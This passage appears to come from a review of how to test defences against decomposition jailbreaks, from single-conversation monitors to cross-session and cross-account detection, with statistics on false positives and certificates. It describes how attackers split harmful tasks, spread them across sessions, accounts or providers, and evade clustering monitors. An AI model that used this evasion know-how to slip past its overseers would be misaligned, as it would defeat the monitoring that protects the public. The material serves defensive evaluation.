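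To look for successes that the judge missed, the experts would also review a random sample of the 9,700 reported failures. If they checked 600 and found no successes, they could be 95% confident that at most about 0.5% of the reported failures (3 divided by the sample size), or about 49 attempts, were actually successes. The true number of successes would then be between 102 and about 151, a rate of 1.0% to 1.5% for these attempts. This takes 900 reviews and gives a much narrower range than the formula did with 1,000 labelled examples. The range assumes that the experts are right.

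*Beyond Simulations* (2026), a study of a mental health chatbot, used the same method to set an upper limit on the rate of missed cases, with a blinded clinician review of 600 randomly chosen conversations. Psychologists also reviewed conversations that at least one of four judge runs had flagged but the product's safety classifier had not. A jailbreak tester could similarly add to the human review attacks on which the judges disagreed or in which many replies were partly helpful. These attacks are more likely to be missed successes, but the tester has to keep them separate from the random sample when calculating the limit.

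When experts review a random sample of covert attacks, each item has to be a whole attack, including all its sessions and the answer the attacker pieced together from them. If they reviewed single replies instead, they might find nothing wrong with any of them, even if every attack had succeeded.

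## Testing detection within one conversation

Unlike a judge, a monitor on a live product has to decide during the conversation whether the user is working towards something harmful. A test therefore has to measure whether and when the monitor flags an attack.

### From messages to a flag

Pramod and colleagues break a monitor down into three design choices:

- The view is the text the monitor reads each time, such as the current message, all the user's messages or the whole conversation so far.
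- The cadence determines which messages get a score. Some monitors score every message, and others only the assistant's.
- The scoring function turns the text into a suspicion score, from 1 to 10 in their tests.

The operator then sets a threshold. The first message that scores at or above it is the first flag, and a live product could stop the conversation there.

Lowering a monitor's threshold catches more attacks but also flags more innocent users, and every extra message gives the monitor another chance to make a mistake. If it wrongly flags 1% of innocent messages, independently of each other, it will flag about 18% of innocent 20-message conversations. Testers should therefore count false positives per conversation.

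Researchers often compare monitors using the AUC (area under the curve), which doesn't require choosing a threshold. It is the chance that a monitor scores a randomly chosen attack above a randomly chosen innocent case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Pramod and colleagues use the highest score the monitor gives at any point in a conversation as the score for that conversation.

A high AUC does not guarantee a usable threshold. As the monitor, Claude Haiku 4.5 had an AUC of 0.945 but caught only 55% of attacks under a 10% cap on false positives. It gave whole-number scores, and a threshold of 9 flagged about 14% of innocent conversations, so only a threshold of 10 met the cap. With a 2% cap, the open model Gemma 4 had no usable threshold in five of six combinations of monitor design and attack type.

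### Why scoring each message alone is not enough

If the student from the robot contest asks about batteries, motors and sensors in one session, each question looks like a hobbyist's. A filter that scores each message separately misses the evidence, which is in how the questions fit together.

Adding up the separate scores doesn't solve this problem, because the total grows no faster for the student than for the hobbyist. In *Breaking the Assumptions*, Pratap, Kasyap and Tripathy (2026) tested a monitor that adds up evidence from each turn, and the monitor missed 87.9% of successful jailbreaks on six open models. A monitor needs to reread the whole text to detect that the parts belong to one design.

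Pramod and colleagues tested monitors on decomposition attacks within one conversation, comparing those that read the whole conversation with those that read only the current message. For all nine models that ran both, reading the whole conversation gave a higher AUC, by 0.033 to 0.089. In a closer comparison, Gemma 4 rated the agent's latest action with and without the earlier conversation. With false positives capped at 10%, including the earlier conversation raised recall from 78% to 94%.

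The single-message monitor still caught most attacks because it read the agent's messages, some of which were harmful on their own, such as one announcing that the agent was about to send a phishing email. The difference would probably be larger for attacks in which every step looks harmless.

### Sequential monitors

A sequential monitor rereads the whole conversation each time a new message arrives. In *Monitoring Decomposition Attacks with Lightweight Sequential Monitors*, Chen, Joshi and colleagues (2026) tested such monitors on DecomposedHarm, a set of 4,634 tasks covering agent work, image generation and question answering. Each task has a version split into harmless-looking steps. Without a monitor, the split versions succeeded against GPT-4o 87% of the time on average.

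A small model with a carefully written prompt achieved a defence success rate of 93%, better than Llama Guard 4 and o3-mini, while cutting costs by 90% and delay by 50%. The researchers describe defending against these attacks as "surprisingly easy".

Low compute use matters because a sequential monitor rereads the earlier messages each time a new one arrives. If a conversation has 20 messages of 100 tokens (word fragments) each, a single-message monitor reads 2,000 tokens in total and a sequential monitor reads 21,000. Pramod and colleagues' results suggest that a small model can be enough. On decomposition attacks, their sequential monitors kept an AUC of at least 0.90 even with a model of two billion parameters.

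An attacker might try to hide the harmful steps among unrelated ones. Chen and colleagues mixed in many random tasks, combined this with automated red teaming, and report that their monitors remained robust. Pramod and colleagues tried a milder version, with a 50% chance of inserting a harmless request between each pair of consecutive harmful ones. Recall fell by only one to five percentage points. But they took their harmful tasks from DecomposedHarm, so their result is not independent evidence that the finding holds for other attacks.

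They also ran Chen and colleagues' nine monitor prompts on Gemma 4. Five of the prompts caught 93% to 95% of attacks under the 10% cap. The other four, which include worked examples, could not meet the cap because they gave the top score to 10% to 31% of innocent transcripts. The 93% result therefore seems reproducible, but only with some prompts and at a false positive rate that few large services could accept.

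### Guard models against attackers who use feedback

Guard models are classifiers that label text as safe or unsafe. In *D-Judge*, Gong, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested three guard models and other defences against five multi-turn attacks on GPT-4o. The attacks covered 159 harmful tasks. Each attack used a judge model to score GPT-4o's replies and revised its next message based on the score.

| Defence | Average attack success rate |
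|---|---|
| None | 58.3% |
| Qwen3Guard (guard model) | 40.4% |
| WildGuard (guard model) | 46.1% |
| Llama Guard 3 (guard model) | 48.1% |
| Neural Barrier Function (tracks risk across turns) | 50.2% |
| Temporal Context Awareness (tracks risk across turns) | 54.2% |
| D-Judge (rewrites replies) | 8.6% |

Even the best guard model let through more than two-thirds of the successful attacks. The two detectors that track risk across turns did worse than all three guard models, so using the conversation history does not by itself make a detector effective. However, Gong and colleagues ran each defence with its original settings rather than at a common false positive rate, so some of the differences may come from stricter or more lenient thresholds.

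D-Judge, their own defence, rewrites each reply rather than detecting attacks. The rewrite keeps the meaning but makes the wording seem more harmful to the attacker's judge. The attacker then gets misleading feedback about which messages are working, or stops early because the judge rates the attack as successful. The researchers measured attack success on GPT-4o's original reply when the attack ended.

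The 8.6% therefore applies to attackers who trust an automated judge. For the attack that was hardest for D-Judge to stop, the success rate fell from 73.0% to 17.0%, but it was 30.8% when the attacker continued after getting the judge's top score. In a test with a different scoring prompt and GPT-5.4 as the attacker's judge, the success rate fell only from 65.2% to 34.8%. Gong and colleagues acknowledge that D-Judge is unlikely to work against someone who prepares the messages on another model. A person who reads the replies might not be misled either, so a developer testing this kind of defence needs to include human attackers.

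### A detector that uses gradients

Some detectors use the protected model's internal calculations. GradSafe, originally a detector for single prompts, pairs the user's text with the reply "Sure" and calculates the gradient, which shows how the model's parameters would have to change to make that reply more likely. It then measures how closely the gradient's direction matches the average direction for known harmful requests.

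Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, extended GradSafe to conversations by scoring a sliding window of one or more user messages and taking the highest score. They tested it on the 537 human-written jailbreaks that Li, Han and colleagues published, and on 149 successful attacks by Crescendo, the automated attack that escalates gradually. The table shows results with Llama 3.1 8B.

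| Attacks | Innocent conversations | Messages per window | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written | 183 written by a model | 3 | 0.98 |
| Human-written | 2,000 real ones | 3 | 0.76 |
| Human-written | 2,000 real ones | 1 | 0.81 |
| Human-written | 2,000 real ones | All | 0.74 |
| Crescendo | 2,000 real ones | 1 | 0.50 |
| Crescendo | 2,000 real ones | 3 | 0.31 |

The first two rows use the same detector and attacks. The model-written conversations were polished, mostly two-turn chats about topics such as cooking and travel, while the real ones included heated, ambiguous and policy-sensitive exchanges. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the model-written conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. A few of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so some flags may have been correct, but testing only on model-written conversations would have made an unusable detector look almost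 perfect. *Conf-Guard* (2026), which describes a detector with statistical guarantees, also uses a model to play innocent users.

The detector had an AUC of 0.31 against Crescendo, which means it usually scored attacks as less suspicious than innocent conversations. Crescendo's messages are neutral and formal, and the harmful content appears mainly in the model's replies, which this detector does not process. Sheta and colleagues left the replies out so that the detector could act before the model wrote anything harmful.

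More context also made the detector worse at finding the human-written attacks. The researchers attribute this to dilution, meaning that the innocent messages in a long window pull the gradient away from the harmful direction. But with Qwen2.5-7B, the full history gave the best result, although the AUC was only 0.59. *Jailbreak Detection on Large Language Models via Contrastive Prototype Structures* (2026) also found that history helped a different detector. Reading all the user's messages so far, instead of only the current one, cut its false positive rate from 51% to 22% and slightly reduced the number of attacks it missed. A developer therefore has to test each detector with and without the history, on the model it will protect.

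### Whether the model recognises the goal

The model also reads the whole conversation and could refuse once the goal becomes clear. In *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?*, Fu, Shahgir and colleagues (2026) tested this with 100 harmful requests and 15 models. They either stated the request outright or split it into two to four fragments. They presented the text alone or inside long passages from books, and added a neutral instruction to combine the information.

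The table shows the average safety ratio, which is the share of replies that did not fully carry out the harmful request.

| Form of the request | No added text | 16,000 tokens | 64,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated outright | 100% | 96% | 95% |
| Two complementary fragments | 60% | 46% | 45% |
| Three fragments that build on each other | 54% | 43% | 41% |
| Four fragments with an unstated link | 52% | 40% | 40% |

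Splitting the request had a much larger effect than adding text. Results also varied widely between models. The safety ratio on split requests ranged from 67% to 92% for GPT-5.2 and from 2% to 33% for Gemini 3 Flash, though newer models have replaced both.

A model that failed to put the fragments together would give a useless reply, and this test would count that reply as safe. Fu and colleagues checked for this by splitting harmless requests the same way. GPT-oss-20b worked out 95% to 100% of these, so confusion probably explains few of its safe replies. With four fragments and 64,000 tokens, its safety ratio on the harmful requests was only 40%, so it could evidently often infer the goal without refusing the request.

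At 64,000 tokens, GPT-oss-120b's safety ratio rose with reasoning effort, from 12% at low effort to 40% at medium and 63% at high. In a related analysis of GPT-oss-20b's written reasoning, the model combined the fragments without recognising the harm in 72.7% of cases at low effort and 13.0% at high effort. Test reports should therefore state the reasoning effort used.

Safety training also helped, but it made the model refuse far more harmless prompts. Two safety-trained versions of a small reasoning model had safety ratios of 82% and 55% on divided requests, compared with 34% before the training. They refused 41% and 36% of harmless prompts, up from 1.6%.

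A separate model checked all 300 sets of fragments and found that 161 (53.7%) had at least one fragment with a cue that suggested harm. In about half the cases, a model could therefore have become suspicious without combining fragments. An attacker who removed those cues might succeed more often, so testers should report results separately for sets with and without them. The models also received all the fragments in one prompt, so this tests whether they recognise intent rather than how they handle multi-turn attacks.

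### The harm window

A monitor can recognise an attack and still flag it at the wrong time. To measure timing, Pramod and colleagues built a benchmark of about 6,200 agent transcripts. It includes split harmful tasks, innocent multi-step tasks, prompt injections, and conversations that end with the agent refusing. They tested 17 monitor configurations on it.

Each harmful transcript has a marked harm window, which starts at the first message in which the agent commits to a harmful action and ends when the agent takes the action that completes the overall goal. The first flag is early if it comes before the window, timely if it comes inside it, and late if it comes after it.

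In this invented timeline, the student asks an agent for help with the forbidden contest robot, and a monitor scores every message.

| Message | What happens | Score | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The student asks which motors suit a small vehicle | 2 | Before the window |
| 2 | The agent lists some motors | 2 | Before the window |
| 3 | The student mentions the contest's size limit and asks for a parts list | 4 | Before the window |
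| 4 | The agent writes a general parts list | 5 | Before the window |
| 5 | The student asks for a chassis drawing that fits the limit | 6 | Before the window |
| 6 | The agent agrees to draw the contest chassis | 7 | Window opens |
| 7 | The agent saves the drawing | 7 | In the window |
| 8 | The student asks for a complete building plan | 8 | In the window |
| 9 | The agent agrees to write the plan | 8 | In the window |
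| 10 | The agent saves the plan | 8 | Window closes |
| 11 | The student says thank you | 8 | After the window |
| 12 | The agent describes the finished contest robot | 9 | After the window |

With a threshold of 5, the first flag comes at message 4, when the agent has done nothing the contest forbids. A threshold of 7 gives a timely flag at message 6. With a threshold of 9, the flag comes at message 12, when the student already has the plan.

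Recall counts all three flags as successes. The AUC is also the same in each case, because it depends only on the conversation's highest score, 9, not on when the score rose. A monitor can therefore have an AUC of 0.95 and still flag most attacks too early or too late.

The next table shows results for Gemma 4 on split tasks, with thresholds that the researchers set using separate innocent transcripts.

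| What the monitor reads and rates | AUC | Early | Timely | Late | Never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole conversation, overall intent | 0.96 | 88.8% | 3.8% | 1.1% | 6.3% |
| Whole conversation, agent's latest action | 0.95 | 74.0% | 21.4% | 0.6% | 4.0% |
| Suspicious quotes picked from the conversation | 0.95 | 52.0% | 37.8% | 1.9% | 8.3% |
| Current message, agent's latest action | 0.90 | 43.5% | 33.4% | 1.4% | 21.6% |

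The monitor with the highest AUC had the fewest timely flags. Nearly all the mistimed flags came too early. Choosing the threshold that gave the best timing raised the shares of timely flags, but only to between 17% and 50%.

The figures make the monitors look less accurate than they are, partly because many of the early flags were reasonable. Pramod and colleagues reviewed 21 of them, and 18 were on preparation, such as drafting a phishing message, which their labels deliberately place before the window. In two other cases the label was a few messages late, and only one flag was clearly unjustified. The monitor that rates overall intent also tends to flag the user's request just before the agent agrees to it. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its best timely share rose from 17% to 41%.

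Early flags still have a drawback, because the agent might have refused anyway. The researchers made copies of the harmful transcripts in which the agent refuses at the point where the window would have opened. With most models, monitors that rate the agent's actions had already flagged 28% to 48% of these copies. The monitor that rates overall intent usually scored the refusal between 8.0 and 9.3, as though refusing were evidence of harm.

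Whether such a flag is a mistake depends on what the developer uses it for. If the flag stops the conversation, it adds little when the model was about to refuse. If it prompts a review of the account, a refused attempt is still useful evidence. *SafeDream* (2026) rewards early detection by counting the turns between the first flag and the model's compliance, so the flag at message 4 in the timeline scores better than the one at message 6. Testers should decide what a flag will trigger before they choose a timing measure.

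### Why the studies disagree

Chen and colleagues report a 93% defence rate, which suggests that detection is easy, while the best guard model that Gong and colleagues tested stopped only about 31% of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. The studies used different monitors, but several differences in the tests could also explain much of the gap.

The choice of attacks affects how well a detector scores. In a split task, the user's requests together reveal the harmful goal, so a monitor that reads them all can probably infer it. Crescendo's requests reveal less, because much of the harmful content is in the model's replies. In Sheta and colleagues' study, changing only the attacks lowered a detector's AUC from 0.81 to 0.50.

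Studies also differ in what they count as an attack. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (2026) points out that some datasets label every attempt as a jailbreak, while others include only those that succeed. If a detector flags a conversation in which the model refused, the flag is correct under the first definition and a false positive under the second.

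The false positive limits also differ. Pramod and colleagues capped false positives at 10%, while Gong and colleagues kept each defence's original settings. Sheta and colleagues' best detector caught 51% of the human-written attacks at a 10% false positive rate, and would have caught more at a lower threshold. Detection rates from different studies are hard to compare unless the limits match and the innocent conversations are similarly difficult to classify.

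Finally, the studies differ in how much the attackers could adapt. Pramod and colleagues used fixed transcripts, and they note that good results on these don't measure robustness to a deliberate adversary. Gong and colleagues' attackers revised their messages after each reply, which is closer to real use. When a monitor blocks a reply, the attacker also learns that the last message went too far.

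A fairer comparison would test every monitor on the same attacks and the same real innocent conversations, with the same cap on false positives, and let blocked attackers try again. Retrying in a new session clears the history these monitors depend on, so only a monitor that links sessions could connect the attempts.

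## Testing detection across sessions and accounts

Suppose the student from the robot contest asks about batteries on Monday, motors on Wednesday and light sensors on Friday, each time in a new session. A monitor that reads one session at a time can't combine the three questions. To catch the student, the provider has to find them among everything people asked that week and then judge them together.

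Either step can fail, so a test should measure each separately. Finding the messages is often the harder step. An ordinary search for similar text would match the battery question with questions about torch or electric bike batteries, rather than with the question about motors. A monitor can instead link messages by account, which works as long as the attacker keeps the same account. It can also link them by apparent purpose, which works without account information but produces more mistakes.

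### How recognisable the pieces are

Brown and colleagues, who wrote the restricted biology questions described earlier, first measured how well a detector works on single messages, without linking them. Some messages came from attacks on their own questions, which strong models refuse. The others were produced in the same way from WMDP, the public question set that strong models answer freely. The detector had to identify which set each message came from, and the table shows its AUC.

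| Detector | Ordinary jailbreaks | Decomposed questions |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, as released | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Llama Guard 3, trained on these attacks | 0.89 | 0.76 |

The second row favours the defender because the training data was a fifth of the messages, and the same small model wrote all the attacks. A real attacker's messages would probably resemble the training data less.

The innocent messages were unusually hard to distinguish from attacks, however, because WMDP covers knowledge related to weapons, and most people never ask a chat model about anything similar. The results are therefore better evidence of how well detection separates attackers from biology students than of how well it separates them from the general public.

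### A buffer of each user's most suspicious messages

Brown and colleagues then assumed that the provider can trace all of a user's sessions to one account. The simplest monitor would read only the user's most recent messages, but an attacker can push earlier pieces of the attack out of view by sending innocent messages in between.

Their alternative is a buffer that keeps up to 30 messages from the user's whole history, selecting those the trained guard model scores as most suspicious. A second model reads these messages together and labels the user harmful or innocent. The researchers tested this on histories of 10 to 400 messages.

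The buffer raised the AUC only from 0.76 to 0.79 with Llama Guard as the second model, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with the larger Llama-3-70B. Collecting evidence evidently helps much more when the model reading it can connect the pieces of evidence.

The buffer still depends on the scores of single messages. Suppose an attacker sends 400 messages, four of which belong to the attack, and the guard model has an AUC of 0.76. An innocent message has a 24% chance of scoring higher than a harmful one. On average, about 95 of the 396 innocent messages would outrank a harmful one, and the buffer holds only 30 messages.

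Brown and colleagues varied the share of an attacker's messages that were harmful, from 1 in 10 to 1 in 4,000, and set thresholds that gave 90% recall. When the detector scored single messages, about 16% of its flags were correct at the highest share and almost none at the lowest. The buffer was more consistent, but only 13% to 19% of its flags were correct. The paper calls the other 81% to 87% a false positive rate, but these figures are the share of flags that were wrong, not the share of innocent users flagged, which could be much lower.

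### Whether the answers add up to real help

Linking sessions is worth the trouble only if the separate answers are useful once combined. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue that they can become more useful as models improve. Part of their case is a theorem that compares two probabilities:

- *R* is the probability that an attacker who combines the deployed model's answers to *k* permitted questions gets a forbidden result.
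- *R*\* is the same probability if the answers came from the distribution that the model's training data represents.

The excess loss, Δ, measures how far the model's predictions fall short of the best possible predictions for that distribution. If Δ is the same for each question, then

|*R* − *R*\*| ≤ √(*k*Δ/2).

The proof starts from the excess loss, which equals the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Because the sessions are independent, their divergences add up to *k*Δ, and combining the answers cannot increase the total. Pinsker's inequality then converts the divergence into a limit on the difference between two probabilities, which introduces the square root and the 2.

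With five questions and an excess loss of 0.01, the bound is √0.025, or about 0.16. If *R*\* is 30%, the deployed model's risk is between about 14% and 46%.

The bound works in both directions, so the theorem does not show that better models are more dangerous. It also does not establish how high *R*\* is for any real task.

An excess loss of 0.01 is also very small, because Δ covers a whole answer rather than a single token. If the excess loss is 0.01 per token and the answer is 50 tokens long, Δ is 0.5 and the bound is about 1.12. Two probabilities can't differ by more than 1, so this bound rules nothing out. Refusal training can loosen the bound further, since it deliberately moves a model's answers away from those in its training data.

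### The comparison on 600 tasks

Liao and colleagues also ran an experiment with 600 harmful tasks, 50 in each of 12 areas such as fraud, privacy and cybersecurity. A model without refusal training split each task into five neutral-sounding questions. Eight other models answered the questions, and the first model combined the answers from each model. Four judge models then compared the combined results in pairs.

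Within the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, larger models generally gave more useful answers. A separate score from 0 to 1 for how specific and convincing the results were showed a similar ordering: 0.85 for Qwen3-0.6B, 0.94 for Qwen3-8B and 0.96 for Qwen3-32B. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.98.

This is modest evidence that larger models give attackers more help. Qwen3-0.6B is tiny, so its score of 0.85 suggests that detailed text scores well whether or not it would work. When the four judges compared Qwen3-32B with GPT-5.2, they all chose the same winner on only 20.5% of tasks. The experiment also doesn't measure misuse uplift, because it has no baseline for what the attacker could do without the answering model.

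The refusals are more useful for designing tests. Another judge model sorted all 24,000 answers into outright refusals, partial refusals that still gave useful information, and full answers.

| Model | Refused outright | Refused partially | Answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 1.8% | 19.2% | 79.0% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 11.1% | 5.0% | 84.0% |
| Gemma3-27B | 5.4% | 8.7% | 85.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 1.2% | 4.1% | 94.7% |

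In one partial refusal, GPT-5.2 declined to help with a false emergency alert, but then listed what makes a genuine public warning credible. That list is harmless when used to run a real warning system, but it could also help someone fake a warning. Counting any refusal language as a refusal would give GPT-5.2 a refusal rate of 21%, although it withheld everything useful on fewer than 2% of the questions.

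### Searching for messages with the same purpose

Liao and colleagues propose a defence that uses two models. A small one, with 22 million parameters, is trained to place questions from the same task close together, and it retrieves the earlier questions that seem to share a purpose with the new one. The second model reads them all and decides whether the underlying task is harmful.

The defence was tested on 2,005 reworded questions from tasks not used in training, 1,102 of them from harmful tasks. The table shows the results with five retrieved questions.

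| Model giving the verdict | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 76.5% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 74.1% | 8.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | 72.0% | 14.4% |
| Qwen3-14B | 58.5% | 3.5% |

Llama-3.1-8B's recall was 49.5% with only one retrieved question, so the extra context helped. When the researchers skipped the search and supplied five questions known to come from the same task, recall was 77.5%, only slightly higher than with the extra retrieved context. Most of the remaining misses on this test therefore came from the judging step.

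The search would be harder in a real product. For each question, the researchers let the defence search all the other pieces of the task, including any that an attacker would send later. When the first piece arrives, a live monitor has no earlier ones to find. The defence also searched a collection that contained only pieces of tasks, without ordinary traffic.

A second experiment added 50,000 real user messages, but measured only the search. The top result came from the right task 95.7% of the time. This fell to 77.2% after the researchers added five similar-looking questions from other tasks for each search. A few similar questions, of the kind innocent users with similar interests might ask, reduced accuracy much more than the large volume of messages did.

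These rates also apply to single questions, and the tasks averaged six questions each. If errors were independent, a 9.0% false positive rate per question would flag about 43% of innocent six-question projects at least once. Questions from one project often retrieve each other, so their errors probably cluster, which would make the true share lower. A test should report that share directly.

### Linking accounts by similarity

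Attackers have already split work across sessions. In a case Anthropic disclosed in 2025, attackers used its coding agent against about thirty targets and had an outside program divide the operation into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic identified the misuse by combining evidence from separate sessions.

Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, built a simulated attack of this kind. A freely downloadable model, gpt-oss-120b, planned the work and gave narrow tasks to GPT-5.2 agents without revealing the overall goal. The planner solved none of a set of hard cybersecurity exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them with the agents. A standard monitor that caught almost all decomposition attacks within a single session caught only about 20% of these distributed attacks.

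Their monitor works in four steps:

1. A standard monitor scores each new request for suspicion.
2. The system converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. It adds the request to the most similar cluster of earlier requests, whichever accounts they came from.
4. If the request is suspicious enough, or its cluster has collected enough suspicious requests, a language model reads the most suspicious ones together and decides whether to block.

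Only a small share of requests reach the last step, so about 99% of traffic has almost no extra delay.

The researchers hid attacks among innocent conversations and counted an attack as caught if the monitor blocked any harmful request in it. With ten innocent conversations per harmful one, the new monitor caught 81% to 87% of attacks at false positive rates of 2.4% to 3.1%, while the standard monitor caught 75% at 2.7%. With a hundred, the new monitor caught 65.8% at a false positive rate of 1.47%, compared with 55% for the standard one.

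Linking accounts helped in both tests, although recall was lower with more innocent traffic. The share of attacks on real services is probably far smaller than 1 in 100, so neither result is a good estimate of how the monitor would perform there.

Six people also attacked successive versions of the monitor for two months, using 1,159 user identities. They could inspect its scores and clusters, and they found that changes in vocabulary could scatter one attack over several clusters. The researchers changed the design in response. The monitor also caught ordinary jailbreaks, because people who were refused tended to try variants of the same attack from other accounts.

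### Traffic that cannot be traced to a user

*TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) assumes harsher conditions, in which the provider has no reliable account, session or network address for any request. Its system, also called TwinGate, therefore compares each new request with every earlier request from any user.

TwinGate uses two embeddings. The first represents a request's literal meaning, and if a nearly identical request came before, TwinGate repeats its earlier decision. Otherwise it uses the second embedding, which was trained to place differently worded pieces of the same harmful goal close together. If any earlier request is close enough to the new one, TwinGate blocks the new one.

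TwinGate blocked at least one request in more than 76% of attacks with harmful goals that were not in the training data, with a false positive rate below 0.2% of requests. The first block came at request 2.65 on average, so the attacker usually had one or two answers by then. Requiring three earlier matches instead of one cut recall from 77% to 51%. Simulated attackers who adapted to the defence succeeded 18% of the time.

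TwinGate's false positive rate is far below the 9.0% of Liao and colleagues' defence, but its innocent requests were probably easier to recognise as innocent. They came from general collections of chat, writing and coding requests, and the researchers discarded any that Llama Guard flagged. That removed many of the borderline requests that a cautious monitor would wrongly flag.

Bowen Sun, lead author of *TwinGate*, later led a much harder test. Sun, Zhao and colleagues, whose theoretical limits on linking accounts appeared earlier, collected 91 programming tasks and 11,393 innocent requests for the same pieces of code an attacker would need. They rotated which request belonged to the attacker so no defence could succeed by recognising an attacker's wording.

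The researchers tested ten policies, including the public version of TwinGate and an adapted version of Brown and colleagues' clustering. Each either failed to stop the attacks or exceeded the researchers' 1% and 0.5% caps on blocking innocent requests. On types of task the defences had not been trained on, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt.

A reference defence given information about who would combine the answers stopped every attack and blocked no innocent requests. The missing information was therefore who the requests belonged to, not what they meant.

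The two tests of TwinGate differ mainly in how often innocent users ask for the pieces an attacker needs. A monitor that links requests by purpose can do fairly well only when few innocent users ask for them. That rate depends on the subject, so a developer should measure it for each harmful task in the test.

### The base-rate problem

The figures so far would be hard to use on a large service because attackers are rare. The earlier example of a million sessions with 100 attacks applies equally to a million accounts with 100 attackers. In the table, recall stays at 90% while the false positive rate falls.

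| False positive rate | Attackers caught | Innocent users flagged | Flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.2% | 90 | 2,000 | 4.3% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8.3% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |

Even at a false positive rate of 0.01%, about half of the flagged users are innocent. Banning accounts automatically would be unreasonable at any of the higher rates. At 15 minutes per flag, a person would need about 2,500 hours to review the flags in the first row.

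A second check can help. If it also flagged 90% of attackers and 1% of innocent users, and its errors were independent of the first monitor's, both would flag 81 attackers and about 100 innocent users. But the errors are unlikely to be independent. If the first monitor flags a virology student's questions, the second will often flag them for the same reason.

The table's figures are per account, while TwinGate's 0.2% limit is per request. If errors are independent, a user who sends 100 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrong block. A monitor that flags 1% of innocent accounts each month could likewise flag about 11% of them over a year.

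Confirming a low false positive rate takes a lot of data. To be 95% confident that the rate is at most 0.01%, a tester would need about 30,000 innocent accounts with no false flags. In one example from Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, their monitor has a false positive rate of 1.47% and would wrongly block about 400 of 27,200 innocent conversations.

The innocent accounts also have to be realistic. An account made of randomly chosen messages jumps between unrelated topics, while a real student may ask fifty connected questions about one subject. The student looks more like an attacker, so a test on randomly assembled accounts would probably underestimate false positives.

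### What a single provider cannot see

An attacker can also divide the work among companies. The student could ask one provider about batteries and another about motors, then use a model on a home computer for the sensors and the final plan. Each provider would see one ordinary question about electronics, and neither could connect the two questions, even if it perfectly linked the accounts on its own service.

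Local models already do part of this work in tests. The planner in the attack by Brown, Bhargav and colleagues could run on the attacker's own hardware, so the provider would see only the narrow tasks.

Providers can do more about multiple accounts. Brown and colleagues note that new accounts take attackers time to set up and may require new payment details, and that switching between accounts can itself look unusual. They suggest stronger identity or payment checks, similar to those banks use. An attack that needs 50 verified identities is much less of a threat than one that needs 50 email addresses, so a test of this layer should report how many accounts the attacker used, what they cost and how many the provider linked.

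### The privacy cost of linking sessions

To link sessions, a provider has to keep people's messages, or data derived from them, and search them later. These histories can include medical questions, legal problems and confidential work. Liao and colleagues list consent, retention, access control and auditing as unresolved problems for their defence, and present it as a tool for monitoring and triage rather than a finished product.

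The designs differ in how much data they keep. The per-user buffer needs at most 30 messages for each person, though these may be the ones that person least wants a stranger to read. TwinGate stores embeddings of every request from every user. It doesn't need to identify users, but it can block one person's question because of what a stranger asked earlier, without either of them knowing why.

Identity checks exclude people who can't or won't prove who they are, and they attach a real name to the stored history. Developers should report these drawbacks alongside recall, since keeping more data for longer can often improve a monitor's recall.

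### Why outsiders can rarely test this layer

An outside tester can send a decomposition attack through several accounts and record whether it succeeds. If it does, the monitors failed to stop it in time, but they may still have flagged the accounts for a review days later without the tester knowing. If the accounts are banned, the tester can't tell whether the provider linked them, noticed a shared payment card or reacted to a single message. Opening dozens of accounts may also break the provider's terms.

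False positives are even harder for outside researchers to measure, because they need the histories of real innocent users. Liao and colleagues had no access to such logs and could not estimate how common these attacks are. Researchers use public collections of conversations instead, but these rarely show everything one person asked over several months.

A provider could give testers an isolated copy of its monitor with the scores visible, as Brown, Bhargav and colleagues did for their six attackers. It could also insert attacks written by outsiders into a replay of its traffic and publish the monitor's recall and false positive rate, without showing the testers anyone's messages. The testers would still have to trust the provider about which users were innocent, because a successful covert attacker in the old traffic would be counted as innocent.

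## Statistical bounds and certificates

A test of covert attacks produces a count of successes, such as zero in 3,000 attempts. If the attempts meet certain assumptions, a tester can use this count to calculate a bound on the probability of failure. Researchers call such a bound, stated with its assumptions, a certificate.

### What zero successes prove

Suppose each attack succeeds with the same probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that *n* attacks all fail is then (1 − *p*)^*n*. If *p* were 1%, a run of 3,000 failures would be almost impossible, so a tester who sees one can rule out that value. If *p* were 0.01%, such a run would happen about 74% of the time, so the tester can't rule it out. For 95% confidence, the tester finds the value of *p* at which a clean run has a 5% chance:

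(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, which gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 in the rule of three is ln 20, or 2.996, rounded. After 3,000 trials with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is about 0.1%.

The 95% confidence level means that if the true rate were above 0.1%, fewer than 5% of such tests would find no failures. It is not the probability that the rate is below 0.1%, which also depends on what the tester had reason to believe before the test.

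Small tests often come out clean by luck. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, gives the example of AdvBench, an older public set of 520 harmful prompts. A clean result on all 520 is good evidence against a failure rate of 1%, though 299 prompts would be enough for that. But if the true rate were 0.1%, the result would still be clean about 59% of the time. A clean result is also only 1.3 times as likely at a rate of 0.05% as at 0.1%, so it is weak evidence that a developer has halved a rate that was already low.

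Sampling alone becomes impractical for very rare failures. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026), a paper on testing ordinary software, calculates that certifying a failure rate of one in a billion this way takes about three billion runs without a failure.

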